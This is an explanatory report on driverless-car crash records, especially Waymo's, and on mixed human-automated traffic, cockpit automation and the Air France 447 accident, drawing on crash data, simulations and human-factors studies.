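In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those Waymos were stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Another 13 were moving, 6 were yielding to someone, and 4 had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger. The last was in a line of stopped cars that a speeding driver hit. In 12 other crashes, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. One driver seems to have done so deliberately, cutting the Waymo off and then reversing into it twice. In another 12, someone hit a moving Waymo, for example by turning left in front of it or crossing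 into its lane. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo.

That left 4 crashes with mixed or unclear responsibility. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. In Palo Alto, a cyclist riding against a red light hit a Waymo that had stopped in the crosswalk to yield to him. In Phoenix, a car hit a Waymo that had braked for a dog. Near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a child after braking from 17 to 6 mph. The car was under the 25 mph limit but was 40 feet from a 15 mph zone during school drop-off. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

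An earlier Understanding AI article, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, reviewed the 45 serious crashes of the previous six months. It attributed 37 of the 41 crashes that involved a driving mistake mostly or entirely to other people. Waymo's clearest failure was a mechanical one in Austin, where a front wheel came off a moving car and the car skidded to a stop on its underside. In three crashes, a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. These crashes caused two of the seven significant injuries in the sample, so passengers getting out of the car can also be a remaining human risk worth designing for.

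Teoh and colleagues judged the driverless car to be at least possibly the primary contributor in 23 of the 159 crashes they studied, or 14%. This figure covers all operators and includes cars with a safety driver on board. The share was 11% for Waymo and 20% for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Companies evidently differ, so Waymo's record is weak evidence of how another company's cars will behave.

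The automated car struck the vehicle in front in 3 of the 53 rear-end crashes, but the researchers judged it a likely or possible primary contributor in 7. In at least 4 crashes, then, they thought the automated car might have contributed most even though it was hit from behind.

### Who wrote the account

Nearly all of this evidence about fault comes from the operators, who write the crash narratives and redact parts of almost all of them. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts the entire narrative and almost everything else important.

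Waymo's account of the October 2025 freeway crash, in which a pickup truck fell from US 101, shows how much a narrative can leave out. The account, filed as NHTSA's *Report 30270-11997*, gives the time of the stop to the second, identifies the vehicles that had already driven around the car as two buses and two cars, and specifies which corner of the SUV touched the truck. But it gives no reason for the stop, and it does not mention the routing error or that the car was not qualified for freeways. One field on the form records that the car was operating within its permitted conditions. This was a first version, due within five days, so Waymo may not yet have known everything. A researcher with only this text would learn that an SUV hit a truck while changing lanes, and might well conclude that the SUV's driver caused the crash.

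Jang's study measures how strongly such wording can affect a language model reading it. Jang gave the narratives to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and instructed it to decide which vehicle did the striking from the geometry of the contact alone, ignoring fault. The model did not see the separate fields on NHTSA's form for the area of contact. According to those fields, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, of which the model identified only 7. Jang attributes the misses to the operators' framing, and so calculated the 0.121 ratio from the fields instead. Operators fill in the fields too, but a box for the point of contact leaves less room for interpretation than a paragraph.

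Omissions are also common. Among 512 crashes for which the form names a police agency, the model rated 240 as too minor to report to the police. In 237 of those, the narrative did not mention the police.

Human readers may resist slanted wording better than a model does, and the agreement that Teoh and colleagues required guards against one reader's mistake, but not against a fact missing from the text they all read. The 14% figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The overall crash rate is more reliable because it does not depend on blame. The count of who hit whom is also more reliable because it is harder to slant than an account of why the crash happened.

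A few sources of evidence do not depend on the operator's account. In the Denver crash of August 2026, police cited the human driver, Metzger reported. Liability insurance claims offer a broader check, because they come from people who hold the insured driver responsible. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. Although Waymo helped conduct the study, the people filing the claims had good reason to blame the robotaxi.

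### Empty cars and slow streets

The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. This lowers the injury count even if the driving is no better, because nobody in the car can be hurt. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers.

Jang found that 14% of crashes involving empty driverless cars injured someone, compared with 44% for occupied driverless cars and 66% for human-driven cars. Comparing only occupied cars removed about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Even this comparison is imperfect, because occupied robotaxis may take different routes at different times from empty ones.

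Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobbying group, has raised the issue of empty cars with the US Senate. Its president called it "incongruous" to claim a safety benefit from crashes with no occupant when the cars are meant to carry people, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The reply is a good defence of the overall reduction, but not of comparisons of how badly people get hurt once a crash has happened.

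The roads also differ, even though the IIHS study left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human at the wheel. Streets with a limit of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither Waymo nor the government publishes mileage by speed limit, so researchers cannot correct for this difference. Low speeds make injuries less likely, but dense city streets create more chances for collisions, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

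Waymo's own analysis gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, where this choice matters a great deal, Waymo expects 6.71 injury crashes per million miles from human drivers, after allowing for unreported ones, while Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27 from police reports across the wider area. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than that of human drivers by its own comparison and 76% lower by theirs. Both comparisons show a large advantage for Waymo, but a figure such as 82% is not exact to within a few points.

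### Stops that cause or invite a crash

Nearly all the Waymo mistakes that Understanding AI found involved too much caution. The car on US 101 stopped in a freeway lane. Two other Waymos were hit from behind after braking for something that may not have been there. In one case, the software had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", and in the other, Waymo gave no reason. At least one Waymo was stopped in a no-stopping zone when a driver hit it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the outlet that one could ask whether the stop was lawful, or instead "would a taxi stop here?"

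Regulators have treated bad braking as a defect even when the vehicle behind hit the driverless car. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists were hurt running into the back of its vehicles. The agency eventually linked sudden, unexpected braking to four collisions, three of them with injuries. A table of who struck whom would count all of these crashes against the people behind. NHTSA closed the case when Zoox recalled all 258 vehicles. The software could brake much harder than necessary in situations such as when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025).

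Stopping can also be the wrong response after a collision. The Waymo in Scottsdale stayed on the teenager's foot for more than eight minutes, until rescuers lifted the car off. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped on top of her and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. A rule of always staying put would have prevented the dragging but still left the teenager trapped, so making cars less cautious in general is not a remedy.

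Waymo's comparison with human drivers omits some of the harm from stopping. Waymo counts only crashes in which another party touched its car. This is reasonable because police records, used for human drivers, also omit vehicles that nobody touched. But the rule excludes the US 101 crash, and it would favour Waymo if driverless cars cause crashes between other vehicles more often than people do. That same October, a Waymo waiting in its lane to change lanes allegedly contributed to a collision between two SUVs, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13056*. The comparison also omits delays. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and Hawkins notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. The largest known example is from April 2026, when robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, China, and several crashes seem to have followed.

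Bad stops by Waymo's cars could account for only a minority of the 78 serious crashes. The four unclear cases, the one on US 101, the two with possible phantom braking and the one in the no-stopping zone make eight, or about 10%. Adding every crash with a Waymo that had stopped for a passenger would bring the total to at most 14, or 18%. Waymo's choices would have to account for several times as many crashes for its software to replace other people's driving as the main contributor by fault.

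Waymo estimates that automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to, prevents about half of the rear-end crashes in which that car would strike another. At that rate, equipping the cars behind would prevent up to 24 of the 48 rear impacts, more than Waymo could prevent by making perfect stopping decisions. The real number would be lower, because many of those cars must already have had the system. Equipping the rest would also take far longer than improving Waymo's stopping decisions, because Waymo can update its whole fleet at once, while other owners keep their cars for many years.

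## Road safety as the automated share grows

No city has yet had enough driverless cars to show how crashes change as the automated share of traffic grows. Waymo now sells about 500,000 trips a week, which the transport newsletter Changing Lanes puts at about 0.01% of American car trips. Evidence about traffic that is 30%, 50% or 90% automated therefore comes from traffic simulations and from driving simulators, in which real people drive among simulated automated vehicles.

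### Measuring danger without crashes

Simulated cars rarely crash, and their crashes are a poor guide to real ones, so researchers count near misses, mostly using two measures.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until a vehicle would hit the one ahead if both kept their current speeds. A car travelling at 15 meters per second, 12 meters behind a car travelling at 5 meters per second, closes the gap at 10 meters per second and has a TTC of 1.2 seconds. Post-encroachment time (PET), used for crossing paths, is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car clears the middle of a junction 0.8 seconds before another reaches it, the PET is 0.8 seconds.

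A near miss counts as a conflict when its time to collision (TTC) or post-encroachment time (PET) falls below a threshold, but researchers choose different thresholds. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) uses 2 seconds for PET, while *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 second. A given number of conflicts also does not correspond to a fixed number of crashes. If machines react faster than people, a TTC of 1.2 seconds is less dangerous when the following vehicle is automated, and counting conflicts will make automated traffic look more dangerous than it is.

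The simulated people are a bigger weakness. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators move human drivers by simple rules or replay recorded trips. The rules reproduce average traffic fairly well but capture individual differences and adaptation less well. Crash data could correct some of this, but Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024) found little reliable data for *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles' Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios* because automated cars are still rare. They also warn that results from one road layout may not hold for another.

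People in driving simulators know they can't be hurt. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 50 contacts with the vehicle ahead in some 2,800 kilometers of simulated driving, or one every 35 miles. Human drivers on American roads have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. An experiment like this can show whether people drive differently under different conditions, but not how often they would crash on real roads.

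### Conflicts at different automated shares

Simulations differ on whether more automation means more conflicts or fewer. Lin and colleagues simulated a two-lane roundabout without traffic lights, where automated cars planned their moves by searching through possible sequences of actions. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) describes simulations of a large intersection with automated shares from 0 to 100%. In *Optimizing Autonomous Taxi Deployment for Safety at Skewed Intersections*, Yang, Yao and Zhang (2025) studied junctions with an asymmetrical layout and poor sight lines. Li, Li and colleagues fitted the behaviour of automated cars at traffic lights to Waymo recordings, then put such cars on simulated streets in Madison, Wisconsin, in *Behavioral Analysis and Impact Assessment of Automated Driving Systems' Interaction*, done for the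 Federal Highway Administration in 2026. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025) describes a fifth simulation.

| Simulation | Measure | Result by automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (Lin and colleagues) | PET below 1 second | 1.0–3.7% at shares of 20–33%; 3.7% at 43%; about 3.2% at 57%; 0.9% from 67% up |
| Large intersection (*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*) | Safety violations, compared with no automation | 9% fewer at 20%; 13% fewer at 40%; about 11% fewer at 60% |
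| Skewed junction (Yang and colleagues) | TTC and PET | Safest at about 50–70%, then possibly worse |
| Madison (Li and colleagues) | Conflicts | Roughly three times as many at high shares |
| Munich (US Department of Transportation) | Conflicts | About 25% fewer at 100% than at 0% |

Small differences between automated shares mean little. For full automation at the roundabout, Lin and colleagues give violation rates of 0%, 0.9% and 1.0% in different parts of their paper, and the rise in violations at intermediate shares is only a few times larger than that inconsistency. At the large intersection, the violation count at a 40% automated share has a margin of about 1,570 either way, while the counts at 20% and 40% differ by about 200.

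The tripling in Madison is too large to dismiss in this way. Traffic there also moved about 80% faster, and the fitted cars followed closely, with a desired gap of just over half a second on some left turns. Yet real Waymos have far fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. Either conflicts are a poor proxy for crashes when a machine is driving, or high automated shares create a problem that today's few robotaxis don't encounter. The first explanation seems more likely, but the simulation can't show which is correct.

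Assumptions about human drivers can matter more than the share of cars that are automated. Bello and colleagues ran 954 simulations of a street with traffic lights in South Carolina, with 10% to 90% of cars automated. The automated cars learned from radio messages whether the light was red, and in some runs an attacker flooded the radio channel. When the cars responded by driving on using their own sensors, the attack increased their red-light running by 68%. When they responded by stopping, the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing cautious human drivers with aggressive ones had a much larger effect, making hard braking 13 times as common and causing an 18-fold increase in the share of rear-end encounters that were critical.

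Much of that difference comes from how the researchers set up the human drivers. They had cautious drivers follow at 2 seconds and aggressive ones at 0.81 seconds, and gave all the human drivers in a run the same temperament. No real street has only aggressive drivers, but the result is still a good reason not to test an automated car only among cautious ones.

In the same simulations, even with no attacker, the proportion of traffic-light messages that got through fell from 61% when 10% of cars were automated to 26% when 90% were, because more cars were competing for the same channel. Cars that missed messages ran more red lights. A car that also reads the light with a camera could avoid this problem, but the result shows that machines can become more dangerous as they become more common. A calculation with fixed risks would leave out this effect.

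### How drivers adapt to automated vehicles

Chen and colleagues had 63 people drive along a simulated motorway four times, with automated trucks making up about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the other vehicles. At 20%, drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. That proportion fell to 26.8% when the share of automated trucks was 40%, 24.7% when it was 60% and 18.1% when it was 80%.

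Human drivers left longer gaps on average as the automated share grew, because they spent more of their time following trucks. They spent 48% of their following time behind trucks at the highest share, compared with 8% at the lowest, and they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every share. Their gaps behind any one type of vehicle stayed about the same. The rate of rear-end conflicts also stayed flat, at about three per 100 kilometers, because most of these conflicts happened when a driver closed in quickly on a slower vehicle near a ramp. The automated vehicles were all 15-meter trucks, so the longer gaps may have had more to do with the trucks' size than with automation.

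People seem to leave less room around an automated vehicle when it is a car. In the simulator experiment described in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, drivers followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which people also accepted smaller gaps around an automated car. They were apparently exploiting its caution, since the best response to a car that always yields is to go first.

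Human drivers may exploit automated cars more as these cars become more common. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people drove in a simulator with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the other cars automated and programmed to drive defensively. As the automated share rose, aggressive drivers more often turned left without yielding, and both aggressive and moderate drivers took more advantage of the automated cars when changing lanes. Defensive drivers' behavior did not change in either situation. How driving in a city changes with automation may therefore depend on a minority of its drivers, which an average would hide.

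People can exploit automated cars only if they recognise them. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes field experiments in which drivers behaved differently behind an automated car only when they could see that it was automated. Making automated cars look ordinary might therefore reduce exploitation, but it would also deprive careful drivers and pedestrians of useful information.

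### Is half-automated traffic the most dangerous?

Changing Lanes argues that the worst period for road safety will come when about 50% of traffic is automated. Below about 30%, drivers still follow human customs, and automated cars have to adapt to them. Above 60% or 70%, there are enough automated cars to coordinate with one another. In between, neither set of habits prevails. A driver can't tell whether the next car will stop for an obstacle nobody else can see, carry on, or hand control back to a person who has stopped paying attention. Impatient drivers cut in front of cautious automated cars, and people who rely on driver assistance lose the skill to take over.

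If cars meet at random, encounters between automated and human-driven cars are most common when half the cars are automated. Delays and misunderstandings between people and machines could well peak then too. In the encounter model, however, total danger peaks partway through the transition only if these mixed encounters are riskier than both those between two human-driven cars and those between two automated ones.

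At a 50% share, half of all encounters are mixed, and a quarter are between two human drivers. If automated cars never crashed into each other, mixed encounters would have to be more than 1.5 times as risky as human ones to make the roads more dangerous than they were without automation. Based on Waymo's record, mixed encounters are about 36% as risky as human ones, so their risk would have to rise about fourfold to reach that threshold. Drivers who exploit automated cars could raise the risk, but the experiments don't suggest an increase of that size.

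The simulations don't support a large peak either. Only the roundabout has a small rise near the middle, and the skewed junction was safest at an automated share of about 50–70%. Lyu and colleagues found that automated cars reduced traffic flow at low speeds and increased it at medium and high speeds, so even the direction of an effect can depend on more than the automated share. But simulations that move people by fixed rules leave out the confusion and opportunism that the argument for a peak depends on, so they are weak evidence against it. Waymo's record is better evidence, though it doesn't cover less capable robotaxis or the partly automated cars that Changing Lanes counts towards its 50%.

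### Moving quickly or capping the share

Changing Lanes proposes three responses to the difficult middle. Cities could rush through it, stay below it or keep people and machines apart.

A rapid transition would mean taking selected areas from 30% to 70% automation within a few years. Across a whole country, the pace depends on how quickly old cars are replaced. The table uses the current American scrappage rate of 4.5% a year and assumes that the fleet stays the same size and that old and new cars are equally likely to be scrapped.

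| Years until driverless cars make up | 30% of cars | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If every new car is driverless from the start | 8 | 15 | 26 | 50 |
| If their share of new cars rises evenly from 0 to 100% over 20 years | 18 | 25 | 36 | 60 |

Getting from 30% to 70% of the fleet takes about 18 years in both cases. The last stretch would be shorter in reality because owners scrap older cars sooner. The automated share of miles could also grow much faster than the share of cars, since a robotaxi can work all day while a private car is mostly parked. If each driverless car covered five times as many miles as a private one, driverless cars would account for half of all miles when they were a sixth of the fleet. Getting from 30% to 70% of miles would then take six or seven years in the first case. A robotaxi company can raise the share faster still in a single district by concentrating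 its cars there.

Changing Lanes reports that the US Congress has been debating a limit on the number of robotaxis, along with a fee per mile. A cap would keep the automated share below the middle range where risk supposedly peaks. If there is no such peak, a cap would prevent further safety gains. With the values used earlier to illustrate the encounter model, a permanent cap at 50% would hold total risk at 0.51 of its original level, whereas 90% automation would reduce it to 0.14. A city might still want a cap for other reasons, such as limiting the traffic caused by robotaxis cruising empty.

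### Separate lanes and zones

Separating automated vehicles from human-driven ones would remove many mixed encounters without waiting for the fleet to change. Most of the evidence concerns motorway lanes reserved for automated vehicles, and it is not encouraging. Chen and colleagues assigned each driver to one of four layouts. Three had a lane reserved for automated trucks, which began and ended at different distances from the ramps in each layout, and the fourth had no reserved lane. The layout had no detectable effect on following gaps, travel time or conflicts.

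The experiment had 63 participants, but the researchers had calculated that they needed 116, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. There were 1.5 conflicts per 100 kilometers with the longest reserved lane, 3.2 with no reserved lane, and 4.9 with the middle-length lane. With only 113 conflicts in all, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a badly placed reserved lane may lead to more conflicts than having none.

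Even with reserved lanes, automated trucks have to cross the ordinary lanes near ramps to reach their own, and 100 of the 113 conflicts happened in the sections where vehicles were joining and leaving the motorway. People may also copy the vehicles beside them. In several earlier simulator studies, drivers followed other cars more closely when driving beside tightly spaced automated vehicles or a reserved lane. Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2022) tested for such changes with 51 drivers and a 43% automated share, comparing a reserved lane with automated cars spread across all lanes. Chen and colleagues list a later report by the same group among the studies in which drivers changed how they followed other cars.

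Closing a whole district to human drivers would avoid the problem of adjacent lanes, though they would still meet automated cars at its edges. *Changing Lanes* favours such zones, but no experiment has tested one.

### Warnings for human drivers

Cars that share what their sensors detect could warn one another about a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used recorded traffic from four Chinese cities and Waymo's public data to study how this benefit grows with the share of connected cars. For each road user, they scored the most dangerous period during which someone else was hidden from view, based on how long it lasted and how close and fast the two were. They then averaged the worst tenth of these scores.

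Wang and colleagues found that with half of vehicles connected, 65–82% of the risk they studied remained, depending on the location. With three quarters connected, 35–64% remained, and with 90% connected, 16–42% still remained. The benefit grows slowly at first because a useful warning generally needs both a connected sender and a connected receiver. When half of all cars are connected, both cars are connected in only a quarter of pairs. If only those pairs benefited, 75% of the risk would remain, which is close to Wang and colleagues' result.

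Letting unconnected drivers receive warnings removes one of the two requirements. At a junction in Tianjin, only 15% of the risk remained when a quarter of vehicles were connected and everyone could receive their warnings. When only connected vehicles could receive warnings, 34% remained even with three quarters connected. Fitting old cars with cheap receivers could therefore reduce risk more, and much sooner, than waiting for their owners to buy new cars.

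The calculation is optimistic because it treats a hidden danger as harmless once the driver has been told about it. Real drivers ignore warnings, misread them or grow tired of false alarms. The calculation also assumes that messages arrive instantly, but in the simulations by Bello and colleagues, most messages failed to arrive when the automated share was high. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (2026) models how drivers respond to warnings and finds that giving more cars warning devices can increase accidents if the system warns at a badly chosen rate. The effect disappears if designers adjust the rate as more cars get the devices.

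Safety equipment that doesn't depend on other cars has an advantage while few cars are equipped. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) compares driver assistance based on a car's own sensors with radio warnings between cars during emergency braking. Both prevented more collisions as they spread, but the warnings added more safety than driver assistance alone only once more than 20% of cars had radios.

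### Banning manual driving

The most drastic response is to ban human driving. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard proposed this in their 2017 paper *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They argued that selling driverless cars is wrong as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, manual driving should in their view be illegal, because a person at the wheel is then morally comparable to a drunk robot.

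The argument for banning human driving is strongest for risk to others, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's wish to drive. But it relies on machines being safer than the average driver, which is not enough to justify banning a sober, attentive driver who may be as safe as the machine. Milder measures may also reduce the risk. In *Automated cars meet human drivers*, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids proposed that people who keep driving could instead accept extra precautions, such as technology that limits their speed.

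A ban would also take away cars that people already own, and the number affected depends heavily on when it starts. Even on the faster timetable in the table, a ban after 15 years would make half of all cars unusable unless owners could convert them. A ban at 90% automation would affect far fewer people. In the encounter example, it would cut the remaining risk by nearly two thirds, from 0.14 to 0.05, but this is small compared with the earlier fall from 1 to 0.14 without a ban.

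Recent American debate has been more about how fast robotaxis should spread than about outlawing human drivers. In the *New York Times* in December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is clearly working. The cap under discussion in Congress would instead slow the spread of robotaxis. Changing Lanes expects emergency crews, construction workers, rural residents and hobbyists to go on driving indefinitely, and would bar human drivers only from particular zones. Those zones would still have pedestrians and cyclists, so the cars there would need to cope with people who break the rules.

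## Pilots in automated cockpits

Airliners became highly automated decades before cars did. Software flies most of a typical trip, and two pilots give it instructions, watch it and take over if it fails. Unlike the drivers around a robotaxi, pilots work inside the system, and an airline can select, train and dismiss them. Aviation also has a long accident record covering several levels of automation, which road traffic lacks. That record shows that as automation increases, a larger share of the risk comes from the people and equipment it leaves out, and that the automation partly determines how those people fail.

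### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. In her account, the designer considers the operator unreliable and wants to get rid of him. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. Most of what remains is watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

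Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has watched a machine for years may handle the controls like a novice. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than usual.

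People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have had those skills.

Even an expert has to know what the process is doing when taking over. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

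Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do it, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if designers installed it because it decides faster and better than a person. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

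A machine can shut itself down where stopping is easy, but an aircraft in the air cannot stop, so somebody or something has to stabilize it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in simulators. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on operator training.

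The argument implies that people will do worse when they take over, but not that there will be more accidents overall, because automation also changes how often they have to take over. If crews must take over f times per million flights and fail with probability q, there are f × q accidents per million flights. If automation cuts f from 100 to 10 but doubles q from 1% to 2%, accidents fall from 1 to 0.2 per million flights. Accident statistics measure this product, but most experiments on pilots mainly measure q.

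### Which skills pilots lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away) with different amounts of automation.

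The 16 pilots still flew well by hand, though only 2 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases without the aids and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The worst results came from partial automation. On missed approaches, pilots who steered by hand but kept the automatic throttle and steering cues missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 when they flew from the basic instruments alone. Similar errors on arrival led Casner and colleagues to suspect that the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, caused problems when the autopilot was off.

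Pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route, only 1 of the 16 completed all three phases without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after a missed approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Nearly all of them could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. None of them ever practised navigating without the computer.

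The pilots also struggled to diagnose faults. The researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings and made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all 5 who did not check the other altimeters. Pilots who said that their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training repeats a few familiar failures.

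About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that people lose a skill when they stop following what the machine does, but it may also be that pilots who find navigation hard daydream more.

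Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' performance. The copilot, who was part of the experiment, also withheld advice that a real colleague would give. The pattern matches research from 1971 in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and track the flight. Bainbridge therefore seems to have been more right about knowledge and awareness than about hand skills, at least for pilots who first learned to fly by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their result may not hold if airlines cut back that early training.

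More hand-flying may not restore pilots' awareness. Van den Eijkel and colleagues (2025) found that flying manually does not necessarily help pilots notice problems that their displays do not show. Their results instead support back-driven controls, which move in the pilot's hands as the autopilot steers.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers disagree about whether people cope worse with a failure in more automated systems. They call the amount of automation the degree of automation. A system that recommends an action has a higher degree than one that only analyses information, and one that carries out the action has a higher degree still.

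In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014. Across its 18 experiments, more automation went with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The average correlation between the degree of automation (DOA) and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. With more automation, people also tended to know less about the state of the system.

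Performance after a breakdown fell most steeply when the machine began to choose what to do. In six experiments that compared systems that made these choices with systems that did not, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Keeping people involved in decisions may therefore matter more than keeping them busy. However, few of the 18 experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, and most used students doing simplified tasks.

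Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed crews, who followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

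Wickens and colleagues accept that the field needs such studies but argue that this one tested how crews handled a valve that did not close, while the automation that guided them through a procedure kept working. Working automation may well help crews handle a broken valve. The study measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, it could also have missed a real effect. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

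The valve objection is the most serious, and it also helps reconcile the results. An engine fire with the autopilot working is like the broken valve, because automation leaves the pilots free to think about the fire. An autopilot that disconnects by itself is the kind of failure the meta-analysis measured. Bainbridge had already cited a study in which pilots using autopilot planned further ahead when something went wrong with the aircraft. Nobody has yet settled how large the lumberjack effect is among experienced professionals.

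### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, describes a handover much like the kind Bainbridge feared.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, small tubes used to measure airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

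One of the copilots raised the nose instead, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The speed readings recovered within about a minute of the first failure, so the original fault was gone for most of the fall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

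The copilots had to take over without warning, in the dark, at an altitude where the aircraft needs small control inputs. According to the BEA, they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning made their task harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, could then set it off again and so seem to make things worse.

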